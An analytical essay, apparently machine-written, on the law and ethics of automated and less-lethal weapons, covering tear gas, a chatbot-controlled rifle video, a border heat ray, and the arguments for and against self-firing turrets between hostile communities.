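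Tear gas is treated differently in war and in policing mainly because of the risk of escalation. Protesters have no chemical weapons to retaliate with, but a soldier who sees a cloud drifting towards his trench cannot tell whether it is tear gas or nerve agent, and his commanders may retaliate before they find out. In the First World War, French troops used tear gas grenades in 1914, and Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915. The tear gas probably did not cause the chlorine attack, but it made the limit harder to define.

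Although the effects of tear gas wear off in half an hour, armies have also used it to make killing easier. In Vietnam, American forces used it to drive people out of bunkers and tunnels into gunfire and bombing.

Critics of the ban on using riot control agents in war find it perverse, because it may leave soldiers with a choice between shooting and doing nothing when fighters hide among civilians. The United States still partly accepts this argument. A 1975 presidential order renounces first use of these agents in war, except for defensive purposes that save lives, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war or dealing with attackers who use civilians as a screen. Most other governments fear that a few humane exceptions would lead back to chemical warfare generally. They have the better argument on the evidence of 1914 and Vietnam, though people will sometimes die because of their rule.

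The legality of firing gas from a tower-mounted launcher therefore depends on whether soldiers are using it for policing or for combat. If they use it to break up a riot, they are policing. If militants open fire an hour later and the soldiers use the same gas to force them out of a house, it becomes a method of warfare, which the Chemical Weapons Convention bans. Israel has signed the convention without ratifying it, but the Red Cross regards the ban as customary law that binds every state. A gun that automatically released gas at anyone crossing a line would keep firing after a riot became a battle, a change that a soldier operating it might notice. A sectarian feud can shift between riot and battle within an evening, so the gun's owners could not determine in advance whether its use would be legal.

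### Rifles and paintball guns on show

Hobbyists and artists have also shown automated or remote-controlled guns in public, usually without hurting anybody. In the best-known recent case, an engineer who uses the online name STS 3D built a voice-controlled rifle. In a video that spread widely in January 2025, he told ChatGPT that "we're under attack from the front left and front right", and the rifle turned and fired what appeared to be blanks at nearby walls, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* (2025).

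OpenAI cut off the developer's access. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* that the company said it had identified the policy violation itself and told him "to cease this activity". Its rules forbid customers to develop or use weapons with its services, so it did not have to decide whether he meant any harm. OpenAI could withdraw its software but could not control the rifle itself.

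The video is good evidence that one person outside the arms industry could get a commercial chatbot to turn spoken orders into the movement of a gun. This should interest anyone who assumes that only governments and arms companies need rules. The video is not evidence that the gun could select a target, because the man said where the attack was coming from and nobody was there. Most of the problems with turrets come from classifying people, such as telling a fighter from a farmer, and the video does not show the gun doing this.

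A video is weak evidence of a gun's reliability because the maker chooses which take to show. A gun that failed half the time could still produce a perfect clip after an attempt or two. If a gun makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. A hundred flawless trials are compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%, which would mean up to 300 mistakes a day at a checkpoint used by 10,000 people daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but tests against a workshop wall don't show how the gun would respond to people who run, carry children or put their hands up.

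Intent is the hardest thing to judge from a display, and it depends more on the audience than on the machine. STS 3D showed his rifle to strangers online, most of whom had no reason to think he would aim it at them. The same clip would be a threat if a party's youth wing posted it during an election with the name of a rival district in the caption. A "test firing" within earshot of that district would also be a threat, even with blanks.

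Artists have used such guns to study the people who fire them. In 2007 the Iraqi-American artist Wafaa Bilal lived for a month in a Chicago gallery with a remote-controlled paintball gun that anyone could aim and fire at him over the internet. An American strike had killed his brother in Iraq, and he had seen an interview with a soldier who directed attacks there from a console in Colorado. He wanted to call the work "Shoot an Iraqi", but the gallery showed it as *Domestic Tension*. People fired more than 60,000 paintballs, while others organised shifts to keep the gun pointing away from him.

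Bilal's visitors were volunteers who knew that the rounds were paint, so their actions are weak evidence of how trained soldiers behave. They do suggest that distance and mild ammunition together can make shooting at a person feel trivial. In February 2021 the art collective MSCHF tried something similar without a human target, mounting a paintball gun on a Boston Dynamics robot dog and letting strangers drive it around a gallery. Boston Dynamics condemned the project, saying that it opposed any portrayal of its technology that promoted violence or intimidation. MSCHF had wanted to make people think about how such robots might be used in the future, and the manufacturer's criticism probably helped it do so.

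### The heat ray at the US border

In October 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, approved a seven-month loan of a "heat ray" to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which will test it and develop tactics for possible use on the border with Mexico. The approval does not cover deployment, according to *Hegseth approves testing of "heat ray" at the border* (Scribner, 2026). The weapon, the Active Denial System, emits an invisible beam that heats the surface of the skin and causes an intense burning sensation, so that people flee. Nothing in the reports suggests that it selects its own targets. It is relevant here because officials also defend it as non-lethal, and because its targets would be people crossing a border, few of whom threaten anybody's life.

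The military argues that border agents need options between doing nothing and using lethal force. *Directed Energy Weapons*, an article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes the beam's effects as "compelling but reversible". The pain stops when a person leaves the beam, though Scribner notes that tingling or tenderness can last 10 to 15 minutes. The safety record in testing is good. The Pentagon has counted more than 11,000 exposures of volunteers, and two incidents caused second-degree burns, one in a laboratory in 1999 and one in a training exercise in 2007.

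Those volunteers were adults who knew what was coming and could step aside. A group of migrants might include a child, somebody asleep, or a man pinned against a fence by the crowd behind him. The weapon is harmless only if its target can get away, and the target may not know which way to go. The Pentagon says that a lethal exposure would have to last many times longer than the one that makes people flee. *Trump Admin to Blast Immigrants With Heat-Ray Gun* (Wilkins, 2026) repeats a 2010 statement by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, that there is "good evidence" the weapon could cause death. Both statements can be true, because the beam can kill if somebody holds it on a person for long enough. Operators prevent this by following procedure, but in 2007 an airman was overexposed and burned on an exercise because his trained colleagues made procedural errors.

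Kirstjen Nielsen, who ran DHS in 2018, rejected a proposal to use the weapon against migrants. This time, according to Wilkins, the Defense Department will not be responsible for the consequences under the terms of the loan. Hegseth's deputy chief of staff, Patrick Weaver, called the border "a battle lab for testing new systems". Weaver said this with pride, though it resembles Amro's complaint about Hebron. Jared Keller, who writes a newsletter on laser weapons, told Scribner that the system has always raised ethical questions because its purpose is to inflict pain, and that he "simply would not do this".

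### Whether the difference is one of kind

A person gassed by mistake can recover, complain, give evidence and sue, but a person shot dead can't be helped by an apology or better software. At the hypothetical checkpoint where software flagged about 100 civilians along with 9 fighters, using gas would be a scandal, while using bullets would be a massacre. Both uses target people, but they are not morally the same because the harm to those people is so different.

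Proportionality is also a reason to give officers non-lethal weapons. Police rules require officers to try lesser means first, which they can do only if they have some. The UN Basic Principles on the use of force call on governments to develop non-lethal incapacitating weapons and to evaluate and control them carefully. An officer on a tower who has only a rifle may shoot a youth carrying a firebomb when a sponge-tipped round would have been enough.

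Whether harm is reversible depends on the injury, though owners like to describe the weapon itself as reversible. If about 15% of the injured people in the medical literature suffered permanent disability, the important distinction is within the less-lethal category, between gas whose effects wear off and rounds that can blind. A self-firing launcher loaded with sponge-tipped rounds would belong to the second group. Reversible harm can also be discriminatory. A gun that gassed only one sect's processions would select people for force by religion, even if everyone recovered within hours.

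Turrets differ in how easily their owners can change the ammunition. Some launchers can fire only large, slow munitions, whereas other mounts can carry a rifle. VICE noted that Smart Shooter did not advertise the Hebron launcher on its website but offered two other automated turrets that take an assault rifle. The army's promise of no live fire was an order about ammunition, which a commander can withdraw. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that automated systems might reduce violence, but that without international norms they would eventually use deadly force.

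In Israel the order was reversed. The army put its machine guns on the Gaza fence 15 years before the launchers appeared in Hebron, so the launchers did not lead it to accept remote killing. The sequence looks more like the movement from battlefield to policing that Privacy International describes. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) makes the related point that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons made for use against people. A promise to use only certain ammunition would be more credible if the launcher physically could not fire anything else and outsiders were allowed to inspect it. Neither the army nor the company is reported to have offered that.

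People are also tempted to fire mild weapons more often, which can cancel the benefit. As a rough calculation, suppose that one live shot in ten kills and another one in ten disables somebody for life, while plastic rounds kill at the Northern Irish rate of one death per 7,000, with about six lasting disabilities for each death, as in the BMJ Open review. Replacing one live shot with plastic rounds then saves lives on balance only if soldiers fire fewer than about 700 of them, and reduces lasting disabilities only if they fire fewer than about 120. In 1981, during the protests over the deaths of republican hunger strikers, soldiers and police in Northern Ireland fired nearly 30,000 plastic rounds. These would have had to replace some 250 live shots to prevent as many disabilities as they caused. They may have done so, but nobody records the live shots that soldiers would otherwise have fired.

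The numbers are crude, but they show that the dispute is about what less-lethal turrets replace. The turrets are a large improvement if they mostly replace rifles, but they add injuries if they mostly replace a soldier shouting or doing nothing. Reports of gas drifting through Al-Aroub almost nightly suggest that the launchers were not used only when a soldier would otherwise have shot somebody. However, soldiers on foot had already fired a lot of gas in the camp, so the launchers may have changed the amount less than residents believed.

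States negotiating in Geneva have treated the difference between lethal and non-lethal use as one of degree. Point B of the December 2025 draft, which covers use without loss of life, would prevent a government from exempting an autonomous machine gun by ordering it to shoot at legs. An earlier version, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, also defined "lethal" as having the capacity to cause death to a person, but Acheson records that the chair removed that definition. Privacy International notes that several states, campaigners and the Red Cross would rather drop the word "lethal" because it keeps some weapons out of the discussion.

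The September 2026 text brought the idea back by requiring that the engagement be of a kind that can kill. Because the test is capability, it covers a rifle turret that fires on its own even when the turret only wounds. A self-firing launcher for sponge-tipped rounds is a harder case. Its owner would say that it was built to stop people, which the chair ruled irrelevant, and then that it cannot kill, which is a factual claim. The 53 deaths in the BMJ Open review are strong evidence against that claim. The owner of a launcher that can fire only gas would have a better case. If anyone automated the heat ray, the answer might depend on whether its operating limits counted as part of the system.

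The launchers in Hebron and Al-Aroub fall outside the definition as long as a soldier really does choose each target. The CCW applies in occupied territory, so a version that fired on its own in the West Bank could come within the Geneva text. One on the US border would not, whatever it fired, because the convention does not cover policing in peacetime. American constitutional law and human rights law would apply there, and under either an official would have to explain why it was necessary to hurt someone who had only crossed a line.

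## The case for automated turrets between hostile communities

Defenders of automated weapons need to show only that a machine would do less harm than the guard it would replace, not that it judges people well. That guard may be a frightened conscript or a militiaman whose cousin was shot dead last week. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that critics tend to imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls anger, and cites decades of psychological research to argue that no such soldier exists.

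Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it can show that the weapon can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reject such comparisons as unproductive. Heller replies that anyone who refuses to compare would have to oppose the machine even if it killed fewer civilians. His argument is stronger, since a ban that cost lives would need a strong justification.

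However, Heller expects machines to pass this test first in the air and at sea, and says they may need decades to pass it in close fighting in dense urban areas, or may never do so. A street between two hostile neighbourhoods is much more like a dense urban area than the air or the sea.

The case for turrets on such a street has five premises: guards who are out of danger need not shoot first; a machine feels no fear, sectarian hatred or desire for revenge; it records every engagement; it can warn people and escalate by steps; and in a zone that has been emptied and marked, anyone present can be identified as an intruder. Most of these premises come from writers who were discussing armies at war, so a government would be stretching them if it used them to defend a turret on a boundary between communities.

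### Guards who can afford to wait

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could behave better than soldiers. His first reason is that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. A soldier who waits to see whether a man is holding a phone or a grenade risks his life, but a robot can be replaced. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls Arkin's argument by far the most compelling case for moral gains from autonomy.

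In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen starts from a principle that Bradley Strawser, another philosopher, used to defend drones. It holds that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this principle to the risks of trauma and guilt. If an autonomous weapon obeyed the laws of war as reliably as the average weapon with a human operator, he argues, a state would have strong moral reasons to use it. He also expects civilians to benefit, because a nervous soldier may shoot a man who carries a gun to protect his family, while a machine could take the time to destroy the gun and spare the man.

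Danger does make guards shoot too soon, but a gun that can safely wait will do so only if somebody has ordered it to. The soldiers who operate the crane-mounted guns in Gaza are far from danger, yet residents describe almost continuous fire. Riesen's principle also applies only to the just side, and in a sectarian conflict both communities usually believe they are that side. Each could cite the principle to justify putting up a gun, and each community's civilians would then live facing the other's gun.

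Most of the benefit of automated turrets does not depend on autonomy. A remote operator is as safe as one whose gun fires by itself, and Riesen concedes that his argument about restraint and non-lethal force applies equally to remotely controlled vehicles. Autonomy also gives operators some relief because they no longer have to decide to kill, but this does not benefit the people in front of the gun.

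Keeping soldiers safe also makes it easier to decide to shoot. A commander who must send a patrol out to confront a trespasser has a reason to ask whether the trespasser matters. *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022) examines the usual form of this objection, that autonomous weapons may make war more frequent by reducing the losses of the side that uses them. Heller calls this the most persuasive objection to them, but he replies that a ban would in effect keep soldiers in danger to discourage their leaders from going to war, even when their country is defending itself. He also argues that the same reasoning would condemn sniper rifles and high-altitude bombing. Riesen adds that critics have not shown that autonomous weapons differ in this respect from earlier inventions that made fighting safer.

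These are good answers to a question about starting wars, but on a boundary between two communities that are already hostile, the question is how often somebody fires. Suppose a patrol opens fire ten times a year and is wrong three times. A turret with half the error rate, 15%, replaces the patrol, and because its owners no longer have to send anyone out, they let it fire thirty times a year. It wrongly shoots four or five people a year instead of three. Halving the error rate reduces wrongful shootings only if the owners use the gun less than twice as often. This turret would still pass Heller's test, because the test compares the machine and the soldier in a given situation.

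Nobody knows how much more often owners would fire. Heller cites experiments with two Western publics in which support for military action fell as civilian deaths rose, even when the dead belonged to a religious out-group. This gives some reason to expect restraint, but the respondents were judging hypothetical military action. People who blame a neighbouring community for deaths in their own may be less troubled by civilian deaths.

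### What justifies a lethal shot if no guard is at risk

In *Defending the Boundary*, a study of sentry guns for the Geneva Academy, a centre for the law of war and human rights, Brehm (2017) concludes that when the gun removes the danger to the guards, it also removes a key justification for deadly force. Defenders of the guns tend to leave this out. An operator 30 kilometres away cannot plead self-defence, as a guard could if he shot a man running at him with a knife.

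A gun is property, and Riesen himself says that losing a robot does no direct moral harm. If so, protecting the turret does not justify killing a teenager who is hitting it with an iron bar. Killing can be justified if wrecking the gun is the first step of an attack, as it was when Hamas bombed the guns on the Gaza fence, because the owners are then defending the people behind the fence.

Defending other people is the best justification available. Police may shoot someone who is about to kill a third person, and the operator who fired on the men storming Netiv HaAsara was stopping that kind of attack. This justification requires evidence about the particular person, such as a rifle and a line of approach towards the houses, and a reason why nothing milder would stop him. Crossing a boundary is not evidence of that kind, because a man with a knife half a kilometre from the nearest house is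 not yet an imminent threat to anyone.

A stranger might do harm later, and police usually deal with that risk by arresting people. But an arrest requires guards to leave their shelter, which the owners bought the turret to avoid. If they shoot him because nobody is available to arrest him, they have moved the risk from officers, who accept some danger as part of their job, to someone who may be harmless. A post with a lethal turret and nobody who can make an arrest would do badly by the standard of the Gibraltar case, which covers planning as well as shooting, because its planners have left no alternative to shooting.

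The argument has less force in war, where the right to kill does not depend on self-defence. Heller retells a story from Anzio in Italy during the Second World War. British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed, and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was angry because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. The law allowed the soldiers to shoot him. The legal scholar Paul Kahn argued in 2002 that soldiers may kill each other because they share the risk, and that a side which runs no risk is policing and should follow police rules. States have not accepted this, and they treat bombing from great heights as war. But much communal violence never becomes an armed conflict, so police rules apply to it anyway.

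Judges faced a simpler version of the problem two centuries ago, when landowners protected their property with spring guns, which fired when somebody touched a wire. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), an English tulip grower who had lost valuable plants to thieves set a spring gun in his walled garden and asked that nobody be told, to avoid warning off the thief. A young man climbed the wall in daylight to fetch a neighbour's escaped peahen, and the gun wounded him badly in the leg. The court made the owner pay damages, and Chief Justice Best said that anyone who set such a gun without notice was "guilty of an inhuman act".

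In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), an owner who had given notice of his spring guns won. The judges held that a man who entered the wood knowing the guns were there could not claim damages, because he had chosen the risk. The case for marked zones rests on the same reasoning, but the law did not accept it for long. In 1827 Parliament made it an offence to set a spring gun with intent to kill or seriously injure, with an exception for houses at night but none for owners who put up signs.

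*Katko v. Briney* (1971) concerned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that burglars had been raiding for years. Edward Briney and his wife, Bertha, put up signs against trespassing and boarded the windows. They then tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to the door, lowering the barrel at her suggestion so that it would hit an intruder's legs. The shot blew away part of Marvin Katko's leg when he came to steal old bottles and jars. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award although he was a thief. It relied on the principle that an owner may not do through a device what he could not lawfully do in person, and Briney could not lawfully have shot a man for taking jars.

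A defender of turrets can argue from the same principle that if an owner could lawfully shoot a gunman who is firing at a house, a device that fires only at such gunmen does only what its owner could do. The Iowa court's reasoning leaves room for this argument. California's Supreme Court was stricter in *People v. Ceballos* (1974), after a trap gun in a garage shot a 16-year-old boy in the face. The court refused to excuse the owner even if he might have been entitled to shoot the boy himself, noting that such a device would also fire at a child or a firefighter who came through the door.

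The comparison with spring guns is weaker for a modern turret, which can detect more about a visitor than a tripwire can. It is weakest for a remote-controlled gun whose operator can see and hear the visitor, because that operator is close to being present in person. A turret that fires at anyone who crosses a line repeats the Brineys' mistake of shooting without judging whether the visitor is a threat. These cases concern private property in peacetime and do not bind an army at war, but a neighbourhood committee that puts a gun on a roof has much the same legal standing as Edward Briney had as a private landowner.

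### A gun that feels no hatred

The argument for machines that feel no fear or hatred rests on evidence about how people behave. Arkin cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, published in 2006, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating non-combatants and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as others to have mistreated someone. Violations were also more common among those who had lost a member of their team. Many guards on a communal boundary have lost relatives, so the figures there could well be worse.

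Heller adds that accidents kill more civilians in combat than cruelty does. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Tired, frightened people misidentify others more often, and a machine does not get tired. But a machine can misidentify people for other reasons, so this evidence supports a turret only if it classifies people more accurately than the guard does. The estimate also concerns an army that was mostly trying to spare civilians, whereas much of the killing in sectarian conflicts is deliberate.

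A turret's lack of emotion does little to prevent deliberate killing, because whoever sets its target profile may act out of hatred. Heller's own reply to critics who say that only people should decide to kill supports this point. He rightly argues that people still decide, because they chose which kinds of individual the weapon would attack. A bigoted commander can therefore set rules that target the group he hates.

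Arkin says that the motives behind killings of civilians, including genocidal thinking, revenge, collective punishment and the wish to kill people before they grow up to fight, are alien to artificial intelligence. Most of these motives, though, belong to leaders who plan, and the machine is programmed to carry out their plans. Heller argues that the people who program and activate a weapon make better decisions than soldiers in combat because they have time and are not under fire. These conditions reduce mistakes, but not prejudice that people hold calmly. The East German officials who ordered their border troops to "annihilate" fugitives, for example, did so at a meeting.

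Machines also lack the feelings that sometimes stop people from shooting. Arkin reports an American study from the Second World War in which only 15% of the infantrymen interviewed had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned that study, and Heller cites a firing rate of about 90% in Vietnam, after armies had changed their training. If guards who went to school with the people across the road are reluctant to shoot them, a turret would remove that reluctance along with the hatred. Heller thinks the loss would be small, because soldiers seem far more likely to carry out an illegal order than to disobey it.

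Heller and Arkin propose building the basic rules of war into the weapon as a substitute for conscience, so that it will not attack anyone it identifies as a civilian. In Arkin's design, changing those rules would take two people with separate permission. This could stop a rogue officer in an army with independent lawyers. But in a militia the two people would be comrades, and the leaders who want to shoot their neighbours would have to install the safeguard. The safeguard also fails when the machine cannot tell who is a civilian, which is the usual difficulty where fighters wear no uniform. Heller accepts that some judgements about civilians who join in fighting need a human.

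He also responds to the concern about biased data, saying that soldiers are biased too and that armies can train a machine in many more situations than they can a soldier, without needing to simulate the fear of death. Researchers have also removed bias from AI systems in several civilian fields. This argument is persuasive if the owner wants to remove the bias. Before the gun is switched on, an outside body could test whether it treats both communities alike. If the owner refused the test, the neighbours would have good reason to disbelieve everything else it said about the gun.

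### Who keeps the recordings

In the survey Arkin cites, 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. A robot has no comrades to protect, and Arkin suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations, and that their presence might prevent some. A turret already needs cameras, so it can record its own shots at almost no extra cost. When the two sides give conflicting accounts of a shooting at a communal boundary, a reliable recording could prevent another.

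However, the operator controls the recording. Brehm notes that the control centres for Israel's guns on the Gaza fence reportedly filmed the whole area constantly, yet the army refused to say how many Palestinians the guns had killed. After one shooting in 2010, a news report left it unclear whether the casualties were farmers or gunmen. The control centre may well have had footage that would have settled the question. An army has understandable reasons to keep some footage secret, since it shows attackers what the cameras can see. But if the army publishes only the footage that supports its account, the other community will soon treat every recording as propaganda.

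Even complete footage that shows a man falling and what he was carrying cannot show why he was there. If software classified him, investigators also need to know its settings at that moment, which the owner may have changed since.

The premise would be much stronger if someone other than the owner held the records. A court or monitoring mission trusted by both sides could receive a copy of the record of each engagement before anyone could edit it, along with the orders in force that day. Brehm argues more generally that states with such powerful means of observation should face higher expectations, so that a state could not excuse a failure to warn people by saying its staff were far away. An operator could accept these conditions just as easily for a remote-controlled gun, so recording is no reason to let a gun fire by itself.

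### Warnings and graduated force

Riesen argues that armies must use non-lethal means when these can achieve their aim without unnecessary risk to their soldiers. Human soldiers can seldom use such means safely, because standing close enough to warn or restrain somebody is dangerous. A machine can stand that close, warn the person, wait, warn again, fire gas, and shoot bullets only as a last resort. Brehm describes a patrol robot that the US Air Force demonstrated in 2004, which used pepper spray on a mock intruder who had ignored its controller's commands.

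This is probably the most practical benefit of a turret, but it is easy to lose when the steps run automatically. A program that moves to the next step whenever somebody fails to obey treats that as a sign of danger, even if the person does not understand the other community's language. The second and third warnings give the machine no new information about that person.

In *Kakoulli v. Turkey* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights considered the death of Petros Kakoulli, a Greek Cypriot who went out to collect snails in 1996 and crossed the ceasefire line that divides Cyprus. Turkish soldiers called out to him and then shot him dead. Brehm reads this judgment and a later one to mean that even if a person ignores a warning or appears to be armed, the authorities must still ask whether lethal force is absolutely necessary against that person at that moment. If a turret follows a fixed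 sequence of steps, that decision is made before the person arrives.

Milder steps also have legal limits. If a turret orders people to stand still until guards come, that may count as detention, and human rights law requires a specific reason for detaining each person. Brehm concludes that a sentry gun loaded with "non-lethal" ammunition needs essentially the same individual human control as a lethal one. A turret that switched from gas to sponge-tipped rounds by itself would already be using dangerous force.

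A defender could accept all this by letting the gun give warnings on its own while a person decides on any force. That would keep most of the benefit Riesen describes but give up autonomous firing, which critics object to most.

### Presence in an emptied zone

The last premise is that once the owners have fenced off and marked the ground, anyone on it is hostile. This assumption is behind a presence profile, and it avoids the problem of telling people apart. Brehm quotes defenders of the South Korean sentry guns who called the demilitarized zone between the Koreas an ideal place for them. One argued that the zone held no civilians, so it was reasonable to presume that anyone who could get in was a combatant. A Samsung engineer said that a person who crosses the line is "automatically an enemy".

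Advocates of automated turrets can fairly ask critics to consider where each turret would be used. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that most advocates of a ban reject every possible autonomous weapon in advance, although the term covers countless designs and settings. For example, a sealed ammunition store in a war is a very different setting from a market street.

The Korean zone is less empty than the argument assumes. A farming village, Daeseong-dong, lies inside its southern half. Brehm notes that North Korean defectors occasionally cross the zone, including a soldier who walked over in 2015, and that a South Korean civilian wanted for assault once crossed into the North. Crossings are rare, but the share of mistakes depends on who crosses, as at the hypothetical checkpoint. If four people enter a strip in ten years and three are defectors, a gun that treats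 everyone as an enemy is wrong about those three.

Klaus-Dieter Baumgarten, who had commanded East Germany's border troops, made the same argument to the UN Human Rights Committee. He said that the mines on the border lay in military zones behind high fences, with warning signs, and that people who tried to cross knew the danger. That may have been true, but in the related case of the former leaders, the European Court of Human Rights found that the mines and self-firing devices, together with orders to protect the border at all costs, flagrantly violated fundamental rights. Most of the people who entered the strip were trying to leave the country, and the warning signs did not give the state the right to kill them for it.

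Judges have been slightly more permissive where the owner is protecting lives. Turkish forces had laid mines around a security post, and a boy named Erkan Erol followed his sheep among them and lost a leg. The European court accepted in 2006 that the state had not meant to endanger him. There was a fence with warning signs, and the villagers knew about the mines, but the court called these measures clearly insufficient, partly because the mines lay on the village's grazing land. Brehm infers that human rights law does not completely rule out such zones, but that their owners must effectively keep out everyone they may not lawfully kill. On land that people use, it is difficult to build a fence that stops every child and shepherd, even if it need not stop an attacker.

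Defenders of the Korean guns could reply that these are peacetime rules and that the two Koreas never signed a peace treaty. Brehm accepts that the law of war gives an autonomous gun more scope, for example around a base in an area of active fighting, if its range and hours of operation are limited. She doubts that many boundaries qualify, even between states that are technically still at war. She argues that a machine cannot start a war by itself, so a gun that fires on a stray walker during a truce is still subject to police rules. In Cyprus, Turkish soldiers shot a Greek Cypriot soldier who had crossed the ceasefire line to greet his Turkish counterpart. The European court held that the shooting still had to be necessary, even though he was in uniform.

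The law of war does not treat crossing a line as sufficient reason to shoot someone. The Red Cross commentary on the Geneva Convention for prisoners of war states that even in camps with a "death line", beyond which guards may shoot, fire "may not be opened automatically". The duty to spare the wounded, which *Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019) applies to autonomous weapons, is another obstacle. A gun that fires at any human shape will keep firing at a wounded man lying on the ground, because he is still in the zone.

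The two sides disagree less about a gun that cannot fire until a person switches it on. If thousands of troops cross the Korean line, an officer can see that war has resumed. For the next few hours nearly everyone in the strip will be a soldier, so the gun differs little from other weapons that armies use against an advancing force. On an ordinary night it is wrong to assume that anyone in the strip is a soldier, and a guard with a camera has time to look. The best case for sentry guns is therefore their use against an invasion. That is a poor model for a boundary between communities, where the usual intruder is a civilian, such as a boy looking for a football.

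Someone also has to clear people out of the zone between hostile communities before turrets are used there. Brehm reports that the no-go areas inside the Gaza fence were neither clearly marked nor fenced on the Gazan side, and cites an Israeli human rights group's estimate that the dangerous land made up about 35% of the territory's farmland. Returning to their fields did not make the farmers who lost this land attackers.

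None of the five premises gives a reason to select people by ethnicity, sect or political side. The premises about waiting and warning concern a person's behavior, the one about hatred is that the gun feels none, and recordings would be evidence against an owner who chose victims by group. Heller and Riesen both make their support conditional on obeying the law of war, which protects civilians of every community, and Brehm finds that human rights law also forbids such selection. Owners could most easily evade these rules in an emptied zone. If they give one community passes to enter the strip and let the gun fire at everyone else, its sensors detect only who has a pass, but the people it shoots will come from the other community.

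## Moral and political arguments for restricting automated force against people

Defenders of automated turrets compare the gun with the guard it would replace. Critics make four arguments that apply even if the gun makes no more mistakes than the guard. They argue that nobody considers the person a self-firing gun shoots, that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the death, that a gun cannot refuse an order, and that cheap automated weapons could let a few people attack a whole community.

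### Dying by a sensor match

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, considered a hypothetical case in a 2013 United Nations report. Suppose autonomous weapons obeyed the law of war and saved lives on average. Heyns asked whether it might still be inherently wrong to let machines determine whom to kill, even if they killed only enemy fighters. His argument can be set out like this:

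1. Killing a person is compatible with that person's dignity only if somebody who understands what a life is worth has weighed the decision.
2. When a gun fires because sensor readings match a target profile, nobody has weighed the decision to kill the person in front of it.
3. The killing therefore violates that person's dignity, even if the person was a lawful target.

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argues that the rights to life and due process create a legal duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has judged in each case that the force is legitimate. He names gun turrets and sentries among the weapons that worry him, and applies the duty to policing and border control as well as war.

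Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that dignity depends on the process behind a killing, so even an automated weapon that never made a mistake would violate it. Developers reduce possible targets to data points long before anyone has to decide whether to kill, and no one is considering those people when the gun fires.

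One objection to the dignity argument is that older weapons have the same problem. A shell cannot value human life, and the crew that fires it usually cannot see the people it will hit. A mine kills whoever steps on it. If being killed without consideration were a decisive wrong, armies would have to give up artillery as well as autonomous guns, and few people who make the dignity argument ask for that.

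Supporters of the dignity argument can accept that it also applies to mines. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty, and Heyns counts the machine's lack of morality among the reasons for the ban. But his only source for this is Asaro's article, and the treaty's preamble refers to the civilians whom mines kill and maim. The ban is therefore weak evidence that governments accept the argument.

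Artillery needs a different answer, because an officer who orders a barrage on a trench decides to kill the soldiers who are in it now, even though he doesn't know their names. He could hold his fire because they are retreating or a truce is close. Nobody makes such a decision about a man who walks up to a gun set three weeks ago. If this is the relevant difference, the argument applies fully to a gun that stands guard day and night, and much less to one an officer switches on against attackers he is watching. This argument is narrower than the one Asaro wants, since the artillery officer doesn't judge each soldier's case either.

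Having a human operator does not guarantee that anyone considers the target as a person, because operators tend to defer to the machine, as Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also warns. Face-to-face contact does not guarantee it either. The killers at Rwanda's roadblocks stood in front of their victims and checked their identity cards for the word "Tutsi". A remote operator who shoots people for their sect likewise decides on every death without considering any of the victims as a person. The dignity argument therefore supports requiring real deliberation, which remote control alone does not ensure.

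Heyns calls this question overriding, meaning that if it is wrong to let machines decide to kill people, no level of technical competence could justify using them. This is hard to accept as an absolute rule. If guards would kill twenty bystanders and an automated gun would kill ten, the rule would let ten more people die to keep the decision to kill in human hands. But owners seldom face that choice on a boundary between two communities, because they could give the gun a careful remote operator and keep most of the benefits. Where they can do this, the argument from dignity can rule out automated firing without having to outweigh many lives.

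### Who answers for the gun's choice

If a soldier shoots people who are surrendering, a court can try the soldier. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom it should try if an unmanned aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence deliberately bombs them. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, reasons roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
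2. Nobody can fairly answer for a choice that they could neither control nor predict.
3. The more a weapon chooses for itself, the less its programmers and the commanding officer can control or predict what it does.
4. The weapon cannot answer for its choices either, because nobody can punish a machine that does not suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to fight with weapons that choose for themselves to a high degree.

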